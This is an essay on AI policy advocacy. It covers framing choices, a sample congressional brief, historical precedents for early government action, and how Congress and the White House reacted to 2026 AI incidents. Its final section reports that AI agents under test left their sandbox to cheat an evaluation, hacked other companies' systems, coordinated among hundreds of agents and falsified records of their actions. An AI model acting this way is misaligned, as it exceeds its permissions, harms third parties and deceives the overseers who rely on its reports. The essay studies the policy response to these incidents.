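At a House roundtable in April 2026, members raised very different worries about AI. One asked about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about fake pornographic images, and a third about AI systems refusing to help soldiers use lethal force. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) suggests that politicians usually have a worry about AI already, so advocates have to decide which one to build on. That choice affects which laws seem necessary.

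| Framing | Measures it tends to support | Allies it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A ban on superintelligence; a pause in advanced development | People who find the scenario far-fetched; campaigners on jobs, energy or bias |
| National security | Testing, protection of model weights, export controls; sometimes faster development at home | Supporters of a pause; people wary of military and intelligence agencies |
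| Present harm | Protection of children, privacy rules, limits on data centres | Politicians who fear burdening the industry; people who care mainly about catastrophes |

The extinction framing leads most directly to a ban. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly by its ability to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". But this framing also narrows the coalition. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a proposed moratorium on AI data centres, which could attract people worried about electricity bills (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). ControlAI declines to support such moratoriums because they don't address extinction. This keeps its message clear but gives up a large group of possible allies.

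Talking about national security brings in people who would never support a climate or labour campaign, but it can also strengthen the case for building AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. In Britain, Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords, leads ControlAI's campaign to have superintelligence recognized as a security threat. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would also mean serious investment in British AI. A government could agree that AI is vital to security and conclude that it should build more.

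Present harms are the easiest to prove, and Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that people already worry about them most. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework covers some of them, including children's safety and electricity costs, and a Georgetown analyst told AP that Democrats might benefit from aligning their proposals with it. However, a law on children's chatbots would do nothing about a pathogen, so an advocate who gets that law passed may have used up a legislator's interest in AI without reducing catastrophic risk.

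Some requests fit all three framings. Incident reporting, for example, could cover injured users as well as stolen models. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggests that mandatory reporting, whistleblower protections and "kill switches" might win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. He supports such laws and gives no vote count, so this is a hopeful guess. Even Robert Atkinson, who told the April roundtable that he doesn't think AI is "going to kill us", called for serious federal funding of AI safety research.

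### A half-page brief

An advocate could bring evidence like the December results from Britain's AI Security Institute to a meeting. A brief for a member of Congress might look like this.

> Britain's AI Security Institute asked AI models to attack a simulated company network with modern security controls. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed attempts, and a typical one took about 15 hours and cost $168. A real attack could be harder, because the institute had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, one important Windows defence was off, and a setup error exposed some internal systems. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided, but he gave no percentage. We don't know how likely an attack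 on an American hospital is, and the test does not measure that. We ask you to support $28 million in the fiscal 2027 budget for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. The White House has requested this amount, which is $18 million (about five cents per American) more than Congress provided for 2026. The money would pay for tests and analysis, not for repairs to any network.

The brief makes a small request that has a known price and needs a decision soon. The White House's support should make it easier for Republicans to agree. The brief doesn't propose a ban, which would need a much longer argument. It also doesn't mention extinction, because breaking into a simulated network is not evidence about it.

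A member might ask how sure anyone can be after 12 attempts. If the model's true success rate on this network were 78%, it would still succeed 12 times in a row about once in 20 tries, so the real rate is probably higher. This estimate applies only to the simulated network. If the member asks whether $18 million is worth it, the advocate can work backwards, as Posner suggested, to how much the money would have to reduce the risk. Against an attack that would cost $1 billion, the extra money pays for itself if it lowers the probability of the attack by 1.8 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would, but the calculation gives the member a specific claim to debate.

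An advocate could make the same page more frightening by deleting the second paragraph, with its caveats, and that might work once. But the caveats are public, and a member who repeats the claim at a hearing and then hears the caveats from an opponent is unlikely to trust the advocate again.

### Are the warnings just hype?

Parliamentarians sometimes told García Martínez that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors, since a product that could end the world sounds valuable. She replies that the warnings also come from people with no such interest. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and some employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares. This is a fair answer to the accusation of greed, but it doesn't show that the warnings are correct.

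President Trump made a different objection after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development on 12 September and the heads of several rivals agreed. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump thinks that acting on the warnings would ruin the companies, while the other critic thinks the warnings make them richer. Either could be right about a particular proposal, since a costly licensing system might protect a large developer from smaller rivals, but a ban on its next model would hurt it badly.

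Politicians can therefore judge a company's warning partly by what the company would give up by acting on it. A developer may get useful publicity from announcing that its model is dangerous, but it gives up some control over the timing of a release if it lets outside testers delay it. In September the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relied largely on voluntary measures. AP reports that the accord left advocates of regulation unsatisfied.

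ControlAI's list is persuasive in large part because of the chief executives on it, which is awkward because they are trying to build what the group wants to ban. ControlAI can reasonably treat their statements as admissions, but it shouldn't present them as neutral expert opinion. An independent test, where one exists, is a better source than either the company or its critics.

### Who pays the advocates?

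ControlAI's backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Tallinn has funded work on extinction risk for years and was an early investor in Anthropic and DeepMind. A ban on superintelligence might cost him money, so personal profit does not obviously explain his donations. But rich donors can still decide which dangers get professional advocates. In 2023, *Politico* made a similar complaint about the Horizon fellowship, whose funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to leading AI developers.

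The industry has far more access to British ministers than ControlAI does. lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to late 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the science department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. This imbalance is a reason to want more groups like ControlAI, though it doesn't make their claims more reliable. These groups can help by naming their funders at the start of a meeting, before journalists report them.

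### Can people hear too many warnings?

Repeated warnings may lose their effect if no disaster follows. The closest good evidence comes from tornado warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where false alarms had been more common, probably because residents had stopped taking shelter. Those residents could see within an hour whether a warning was wrong, but a warning about AI may have no deadline, so people can't tell whether it was false or early.

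The public shows little sign of fatigue so far. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. AP reports that in early December a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier development, modelled on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear arsenals. But public concern was already high after the summer's incidents, and could fall if 2027 brings few incidents.

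García Martínez thinks that advocates who believe in an extinction risk have a duty to tell politicians so plainly, and that hiding it behind a more respectable concern would be dishonest. This also means admitting what they don't know. An advocate can tell a politician that extinction is possible, that experts disagree about the probability by a factor of ten or more, and that a computer test proved something much narrower than that. If the politician then supports a testing budget and nothing terrible happens for five years, the advocate won't have to explain a failed prediction.

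## When have governments acted before a catastrophe?

Even a well-briefed politician may be unable to act until circumstances change. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the American political scientist John Kingdon explained this change through three largely separate processes, which he called streams. People come to see some condition as a problem for government, specialists work out proposals, and elections and public moods alter what politicians are willing to do. Kingdon said a "policy window" opens when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide. It may close within months, so advocates who start drafting only after it opens can be too late.

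Some policy windows open on schedule, for example when a law comes up for renewal. Others follow a focusing event, a sudden event that draws attention to a problem. Kingdon used the term for disasters, powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences. Birkland (2018) considers this too broad and limits the term to sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time.

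In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) reports that most of these events changed which issues dominated debate in their field, but the effect depended on the event and on who worked in the field. After an earthquake, seismologists and engineers were ready to press for research and stronger buildings. No comparable group of specialists pressed for change after hurricanes, so even very destructive ones changed less.

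Kingdon's account is easier to apply after a law passes than before, because anyone studying a new law can find a problem, a proposal and an opportunity that preceded it. It also does not easily explain why many policies barely change for decades, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones suggested that a small group often controls both how people define an issue and which institutions handle it. Policy then changes little until that group loses control.

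### A weapon banned before anyone used it in battle

For years, soldiers and military lawyers had this kind of control over policy on blinding lasers. Sweden proposed a ban in 1973 and tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Doswald-Beck (1996) writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. She worked for the ICRC, which held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to find out whether anyone was developing the weapons and what they would do to people. Most of the experts recommended a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

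Governments would give up little under the protocol, since they could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide weapons. But in January 1995 the United States was the only delegation to oppose having a protocol at all. Human Rights Watch reported that US military lawyers considered deliberate blinding legal. Some opponents argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him. Britain and France worried that soldiers who blinded someone by accident could face war crimes charges.

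The ICRC published a short brochure with a picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, which connected blinding lasers, an unfamiliar weapon, to one that people remembered. It also recruited doctors' and veterans' organizations. Two products then made the threat hard to dismiss. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser with a leaflet that listed injuring enemies' eyes as one of the laser's main uses. An American company was about to make a rifle-mounted laser for the US Army that could permanently blind someone up to a kilometre away.

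Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry, in July. On 1 September Perry announced that the Pentagon would prohibit lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and supported negotiations on a ban. The conference that could adopt such a ban opened three weeks later. Governments had called it to deal with landmines, and new protocols were on the agenda only because Sweden had kept pressing for them. The landmine talks broke down, but delegates adopted the laser protocol on 13 October.

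The US Army cancelled its laser that month, and the protocol came into force in July 1998, according to the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). As of 2015, no country had used a permanently blinding laser in an armed conflict, according to Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). However, the protocol only prohibits using or transferring lasers designed to blind, not making them, partly because some states said a ban on production would require inspections.

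Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the protocol banning blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons. It argues that both kinds of weapon threaten civilians, could spread to irresponsible users and raise questions that existing law leaves open. Crootof replies that the weapons differ in almost every way that matters. She lists 12 conditions that help a ban succeed and thinks only one, public campaigning, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. An army without blinding lasers can temporarily dazzle its enemies instead, but an army without autonomous weapons may have no substitute that reacts faster than a person can.

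Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, also conclude that a weapon's military value matters most. They add that states need a clear limit they can follow in wartime. Early in the twentieth century, governments tried to restrict submarine warfare and bombing from the air, but abandoned their restraint when the rules proved impractical in war. These arguments are strongest against a complete ban. Crootof, Scharre and Lamberth all think states might accept narrower rules. The Senate committee's proposed ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is one such rule.

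### The search for dangerous asteroids

Asteroids, unlike weapons, have no military defenders, but for years few people in Washington worried about them. In 1991 a House committee argued that a large impact was extremely unlikely but would do so much damage that it was "only prudent" to assess the threat, according to NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008). David Morrison, a NASA scientist who testified in 1993, recalled "very little recognition or support outside this committee" (Morrison 2002, in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*). He had presented Congress with a plan for a telescope survey before most members saw asteroids as a problem.

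In July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks that people could see through small telescopes. The collision was a focusing event that harmed nobody. The next month, NASA appointed a committee to plan a search for objects that cross the Earth's orbit and are about a kilometre or more wide. Eugene Shoemaker, who had helped discover the comet, led the committee. Congress had asked for the plan and was already interested before the collision, so the collision may only have made the decision easier.

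A NASA working group estimated that there were about 2,000 such objects, of which astronomers had found only 7%. It estimated a chance of about one in a thousand that an undiscovered one would hit the Earth during an average American's lifetime. In 1998, NASA set out to find at least 90% of them within about ten years. By 2011, astronomers had lowered their estimate of the total to about 1,000, and NASA had found 93% of those, according to ECN's *NASA catalogs thousands asteroids near Earth* (2011).

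Congress then asked NASA to do much more but provided little money for it. A 2005 law told NASA to find 90% of the objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. According to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019), the search got less than $4 million a year for several years, less than the travel budget for staff at NASA headquarters. By January 2019, astronomers had found about 40% of these objects.

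Nobody had campaigned against the search, and the case for it hadn't changed when the money finally came. Dreier, who works for the Planetary Society, an American group that campaigns for space exploration, attributes much of the increase in funding to unrelated political interests. In 2010 the Obama administration cancelled a programme to return to the Moon and planned to send astronauts to an asteroid instead, so NASA had to find a suitable one. Congress later funded DART, a test of whether a spacecraft could deflect an asteroid. Dreier suspects it did so partly because the Maryland laboratory in charge needed a new mission.

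Annual spending rose from $3.7 million in 2009 to $157 million in 2019. Dreier points out that the White House had already decided to double the budget for fiscal 2014 when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured about 1,500 people, so the meteor did not prompt that increase.

DART hit a small asteroid in 2022 and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Congress has since provided $300 million for fiscal 2026 for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for the 140-metre objects. That was more than the $266.3 million the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. A congressional committee's bill for fiscal 2027 includes another $283.7 million to keep the launch on schedule (AGU (2026)). The telescope could launch as early as autumn 2027 (The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact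 may still impact planetary defense* (2025)), so its search may start more than 20 years after Congress first ordered one.

### Paying to secure Soviet weapons

Congress acted much faster in 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing. It had 30,000 nuclear warheads, enough material for 60,000 more and 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to NTI (2012), a group that Senator Sam Nunn helped to found. In August, hard-line Soviet leaders attempted a coup and cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev's communications, which left other governments wondering who controlled the weapons.

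Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and his House counterpart, Les Aspin, proposed spending $1 billion on humanitarian aid and on dismantling weapons. They had to drop the plan in November because members of both parties wanted to spend the money at home during hard economic times and President George H. W. Bush would not endorse it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill*.

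About a week later Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar tried again with a narrower proposal to control "loose nukes", as a Harvard study warned of the same danger (Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet 'Loose Nukes'*). The Senate approved it by 86 votes to 8. The act let the Pentagon transfer $400 million from its existing accounts, according to the Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*. That was about 0.14% of the $291 billion defence bill. The sponsors now presented the plan as American defence rather than foreign aid, but they had also made it smaller, so the new description probably wasn't the only reason it passed.

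The Harvard study helped convince Nunn, Lugar and their colleagues, according to Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report*. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded the group that produced the study. Open Philanthropy also funds policy research, so it has an interest in believing that such research works. In an interview with the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Lugar instead emphasized a conversation in which he heard that the weapons were poorly guarded and asked what help was needed.

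By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent their nuclear warheads to Russia with American help. The programme eventually helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. Critics complained that the aid let Russia spend more of its own money on new weapons. Lugar thought the programme had largely run its course by June 2013, as Russia became less willing to cooperate. Nobody can know whether terrorists would otherwise have obtained a bomb, but officials could at least count the warheads and show Congress what it was paying for.

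### Pandemic plans without lasting money

Pandemic preparedness had stronger historical evidence behind it than any of these programmes, because influenza had killed tens of millions of people in 1918. When a dangerous bird flu spread in 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion, and Congress provided about $6 billion within a year. The money paid for vaccine research, antiviral drugs and planning. Swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 each led to billions more in emergency funding.

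The routine budgets were less secure. Federal grants to help states prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in fiscal 2002 to $675 million in 2020. The government handed out about 85 million protective masks from its stockpile during the swine flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. Congress created a permanent prevention fund in 2010, but in 2012 it cut $6.25 billion from the fund's future budgets, mainly to avoid a cut in doctors' Medicare fees.

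No significant campaign opposed preparing for a pandemic, and the cost was modest. In 2016 an international commission recommended that the world spend another $4.5 billion a year, or about 65 cents per person. But few voters would notice an empty warehouse, while supporters of other programmes would immediately notice a cut to their funding.

Warnings continued until shortly before COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans. From January to August 2019, American officials took part in Crimson Contagion, an exercise simulating an influenza pandemic that spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report that October described shortages of money and supplies and confusion about who was in charge. The same month, however, a new international index ranked the United States first among 195 countries for preparedness.

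The earlier spending helped researchers develop vaccines within a year. DARPA had supported Moderna's work on mRNA since 2013, and government scientists had studied related coronaviruses. But Congress treated each outbreak as a separate emergency. Kingdon's theory helps explain why the money arrived in bursts, because a policy window can stay open long enough to pass an emergency bill but not to maintain a stockpile, which needs somebody to defend its budget in years without an outbreak.

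### When nothing happens

The year-2000 computer problem, or Y2K, had a fixed deadline. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so in 2000 a pension program might calculate that someone born in 1935 was minus 35 years old. Programmers had warned about this since the 1970s, but most organizations began repairs only in the 1990s. The US government and American companies spent an estimated $100 billion, including more than $8 billion of federal money. In 1998 Congress gave legal protection to companies that shared information about the problem, much as it later did for companies that shared warnings about cyberattacks.

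Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. That would have been true whether repairs had fixed the Y2K bug or the alarm had been false, so it isn't enough by itself to tell which happened. Many people nevertheless concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

Some computers did fail. For several hours the Pentagon couldn't use a system that processed data from spy satellites, and a British hospital computer gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Others had failed earlier, including cash registers at a Michigan grocery that crashed because customers' cards expired in 2000. These cases show that the flaw was real, but not that every repair was worth the money.

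The sceptics' best evidence is that countries such as Italy started late and spent far less, yet had few serious problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin used such comparisons to argue that much of the spending was unnecessary. But late starters could install software that suppliers had already corrected for other customers, and some relied less on old computer systems. The comparisons therefore probably understate what the repairs achieved, though they do suggest that some organizations could have waited and fixed only what broke.

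An organization could have learned more by copying an unrepaired system, setting the copy's clock forward and recording what failed. Researchers could also have compared repaired and unrepaired systems in similar organizations. Suppose 2 out of 100 repaired companies had a serious failure, compared with 5 out of 100 unrepaired ones, and each repair cost $100,000. The repairs would have prevented three failures for $10 million, or about $3.3 million each, which might be worth paying for a hospital but not for a shop.

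A similar comparison could help governments judge defences against AI-enabled hacking. If officials can't secure every hospital at once, they could choose the order at random and compare how often hospitals with and without the new protection are hacked. They should also write down beforehand what they expect to happen if they do nothing, so that they can't adjust the forecast later.

This method won't work for an attack that may happen once in a century or never. Officials could still test individual safeguards, such as DNA order screening, but they couldn't find out whether anyone would have tried to get past them.

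### How similar are the AI threats?

| Case | Could people measure the risk? | Cost | Organized opposition | Military value | Ready proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | The injuries, but not future use | Little money | A few governments, mainly the US until September 1995 | Some, but armies had substitutes | Draft protocols |
| Asteroids | Yes, from counts and orbits | Under $4 million a year in 2009; around $300 million now | None of note | Little | A survey plan before the 1994 impact |
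| Soviet weapons | The stockpiles, but not the chance of theft | $400 million at first | Members of Congress opposed to foreign aid | High, since it reduced a rival's arsenal | A Senate amendment and the Harvard study |
| Pandemics | Roughly, from past outbreaks | Billions of dollars a year | None of note, but other programmes competed for money | Some, since it protects troops | Many plans, but no secure funding |
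| Y2K | The flaw and the date, but not the total damage | About $100 billion in the US | Little | Some, since the military used the same software | Repair or replace the software |

Autonomous weapons resemble blinding lasers in that campaigners want to ban them under the same convention, where one determined government can still block a ban. But armies already use weapons with autonomous functions and value them much more than blinding lasers, so autonomous weapons are closer to the submarines that governments failed to restrict. Nunn and Lugar's programme shows that governments will pay to eliminate weapons when this clearly improves their own security, but warheads were far easier for inspectors to count than autonomous weapons would be. Asteroids, pandemics and Y2K offer even less guidance, since no army would gain an advantage by refusing to take part in efforts against them.

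AI-enabled hacking has more in common with Y2K. Both involve flaws in ordinary software, and fixing those flaws is useful even if the worst predictions are wrong. But the Y2K repairs had a deadline and no opponent, whereas hackers look for new flaws after defenders fix the old ones. Hospitals will therefore need money for software security every year and, like public health departments, could lose it after a quiet period.

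Testing AI models for hacking ability is a little like searching for asteroids, since both produce useful results before a disaster. But officials can't tell from a successful test whether anyone will attack, whereas astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to predict whether it will hit the Earth. Restrictions on models also face much stronger opposition from companies than the asteroid search did. A testing budget may be easier to pass if its sponsors present it as defence spending, as Nunn and Lugar did. However, nobody can lock up an open-weight model like a warhead. Governments also can't rely on a treaty like the ban on blinding lasers, because criminals don't sign treaties and a state's hackers can deny what they did.

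Five chosen cases can't establish a rule about when governments act. The asteroid search, the laser ban and the Nunn–Lugar programme are famous partly because governments acted. Many other warnings that came with cheap, ready proposals may have failed without anyone writing about them. A different selection could also make early action look unwise. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine was linked to several hundred cases of a paralysing illness. To learn what leads governments to act early, researchers would need to start with a list of warnings, such as all those that witnesses gave Congress in one decade, and find out what happened to each.

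## Did the AI incidents of 2026 change what governments did?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. This focusing event did limited damage, so the months that followed give some idea of how governments react to a warning short of a catastrophe. Members of Congress started inquiries and rewrote parts of their bills, and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. By early December, Congress had passed no AI safety law in response.

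### From Mythos Preview to the summer's break-ins

Officials were alarmed by what an AI model could do before it had hurt anyone and before any of the break-ins became public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. That month, according to news reports cited in a May letter from Rep. Latta's office, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of banks about the model, Japan set up a financial task force, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access.

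Hugging Face, an open-source AI company, reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to a letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office. The agents had left their test environment to cheat on an evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's services. An independent review published on 26 August, summarized in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The reviewers also found that agents had faked records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined, though they described this as small in scale.

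On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during security tests. The company had failed to notice this for months, according to another letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office. By mid-September Meta had disclosed a similar problem.

The agents entered the systems of Hugging Face and other organizations. The reported harm was unauthorized access, not injury or death, so California's SB 53 might not require a report on the loss of control, though it separately covers some models that deceive their developers.

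### What governments did

| Date | AI event | Government action | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | US officials warn banks; Japan forms a task force | Statement; inquiry |
| 2 June | | Trump's executive order seeks early access to models | Voluntary for companies |
| June | | Great American AI Act draft | Draft bill |
| 6 July | | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Binding law |
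| 16–21 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in; OpenAI admits its agents did it | | |
| 23 July | | FRONTIER Act | Bill |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins | | |
| 3–10 August | | House members question OpenAI and Anthropic | Inquiry |
| 8–12 September | A researcher leaves Anthropic with a warning; company heads call for slower development | Senator Josh Hawley questions OpenAI | Inquiry |
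| 15 September | | Ten House members ask for legislation | Statement |
| September | | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill |
| 29 September | | White House accord | Voluntary commitment |
| 29 October | | House Democrats ask five companies to report incidents within 48 hours | Request for voluntary reports |
| 19 November | | House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Statement of aims |

The only binding law in the table is Illinois's, which the governor signed ten days before Hugging Face reported the break-in. California and New York had acted even earlier.

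Most of the federal response consisted of questions. On 3 August the Republican chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee and its senior Democrat asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). A week later, 29 House Democrats sent the company a letter that asked, among other questions, whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape (Stanciuc, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, who co-led that letter, and 18 other members asked House Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, as MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reports. The Democrats were in the minority, so they could not schedule hearings.

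Hawley, a Republican, had more power because he chaired a Senate subcommittee. In his letter of 9 September he called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after it detected rogue behaviour. He told the company to hand over documents and answer 16 questions by 1 October, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

The senior House Democrats on committees that deal with AI made the 48-hour request in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The deadline is shorter than the 72 hours in the New York and Illinois laws, but companies are not legally required to meet it.

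Trump signed the White House accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP reports that the accord left room for future regulation but focused on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The companies could start on these much sooner than Congress could pass a law. But Trump has encouraged "self-policing", and a company that dropped its audits would not be fined, though it would risk bad publicity.

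The administration also created a Task Force for Super Intelligence, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a letter in which a Democratic and a Republican senator urged Clayton to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats. But work that had begun before July did not obviously speed up. The AI framework that was part of Trump's June order was still secret on 6 October, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

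### Did the incidents cause any of this?

They clearly caused the inquiries. Nobody would have asked OpenAI about an attack on Hugging Face if it hadn't happened.

The incidents' effect on legislation is harder to identify, because much of the work was already under way. In March a British MP had proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems, and in April a US House subcommittee had held a roundtable on AI's dangers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's admission, but it grew out of a draft they had published in June, so the attack can't have been their reason for writing it. The attack may have won the bill some cosponsors.

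Lawmakers also used the incidents to promote largely unrelated bills. The ten House members from both parties who wrote to party leaders on 15 September called the incidents "warning shots". ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* lists some of the bills they wanted the House to take up. One would make developers disclose information about their training data and algorithms, and another concerns AI's environmental effects. Neither bill would have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment. One would expect this from Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which advocates attach proposals they already have to whatever event gets attention.

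Some later proposals match the incidents more closely. Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced the AI Kill Switch Act after the OpenAI attack, and says it would require companies to preserve forensic records so that investigators could work out what happened. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wants the FRONTIER Act to cover the containment of models, and Trahan is expanding its incident reporting. The incidents probably changed some bills, though members of Congress were already writing AI safety bills before July.

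*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), from Rep. George Whitesides's office, gives the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as a reason for forming the new House caucus. Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. That count excludes the three co-chairs, one of whom is also a Republican. But two of the founders, Obernolte and Trahan, needed no persuading. It would be more informative to count the members who had never backed an AI safety bill before July and did so afterwards.

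### Why the House went home

In September a group of Democrats asked Johnson to keep the House in session until it had passed AI safeguards. Instead he cancelled a day of votes, and members left early for a recess that lasted past the election, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

According to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*, Johnson said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building AI, and that any regulation had to be a partnership with the industry. Developers know more about their models than Congress does, but OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic took far longer to notice its own incidents. Their expertise didn't give them control over their models, and it is hard to see why they alone should decide how much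 testing is enough.

Trump argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that new restrictions could help China. Hacking is a crime, but prosecutors generally have to prove that a person intended it, and no person directed these agents. Existing law therefore deals better with a criminal who uses a model than with a developer whose model attacks someone during a test.

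### Were there other reasons for the new urgency?

The actions of *company leaders* are one alternative explanation. A CNBC report, reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, links the September rush to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and to pledges by several company heads to slow development. These events can't explain the letters of early August, but they probably gave the September appeals more force. The accord also fits this explanation, because it came 17 days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and he and other executives signed it.

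The two explanations overlap. The summer's incidents may have partly prompted the warnings from the researcher and the executives. A letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cites both the "multi-agent AI incidents" and the whistleblowers.

Anger over data centres had more immediate results. Voters approved over 40 ballot measures to restrict them, according to Crowell & Moring. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting rules and protect electricity customers from data centres' costs, well over the 60 votes that much other legislation has failed to get. Senators could point to higher electricity bills and to buildings that their constituents didn't want nearby, but few voters could say how a break-in at Hugging Face affected them.

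The election will change who runs the committees, which may matter more for AI policy than all the letters combined. But most voters seem to have voted on other issues. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, and its exit poll found that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. Most voters also disapproved of his tariffs and of the military action against Iran. If those were the main reasons for the Democrats' victory, the AI incidents had little to do with the biggest political change affecting AI this year.

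### Does the exit poll show a mandate for safety laws?

Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy". The evidence is an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

The poll question combined data centres and AI safety, so the results can't show how many voters were thinking about each. If 56 voters out of 100 say yes, 50 of them might be thinking about data centres and six about AI safety, or the reverse. The poll alone can't even rule out that nobody was thinking about safety.

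It also didn't measure what voters wanted done about AI. Someone who believes regulation would let China take the lead could call AI a major factor and vote against a candidate who supports safety laws. Voters can also have several major factors, so the answer doesn't show that AI decided anyone's vote.

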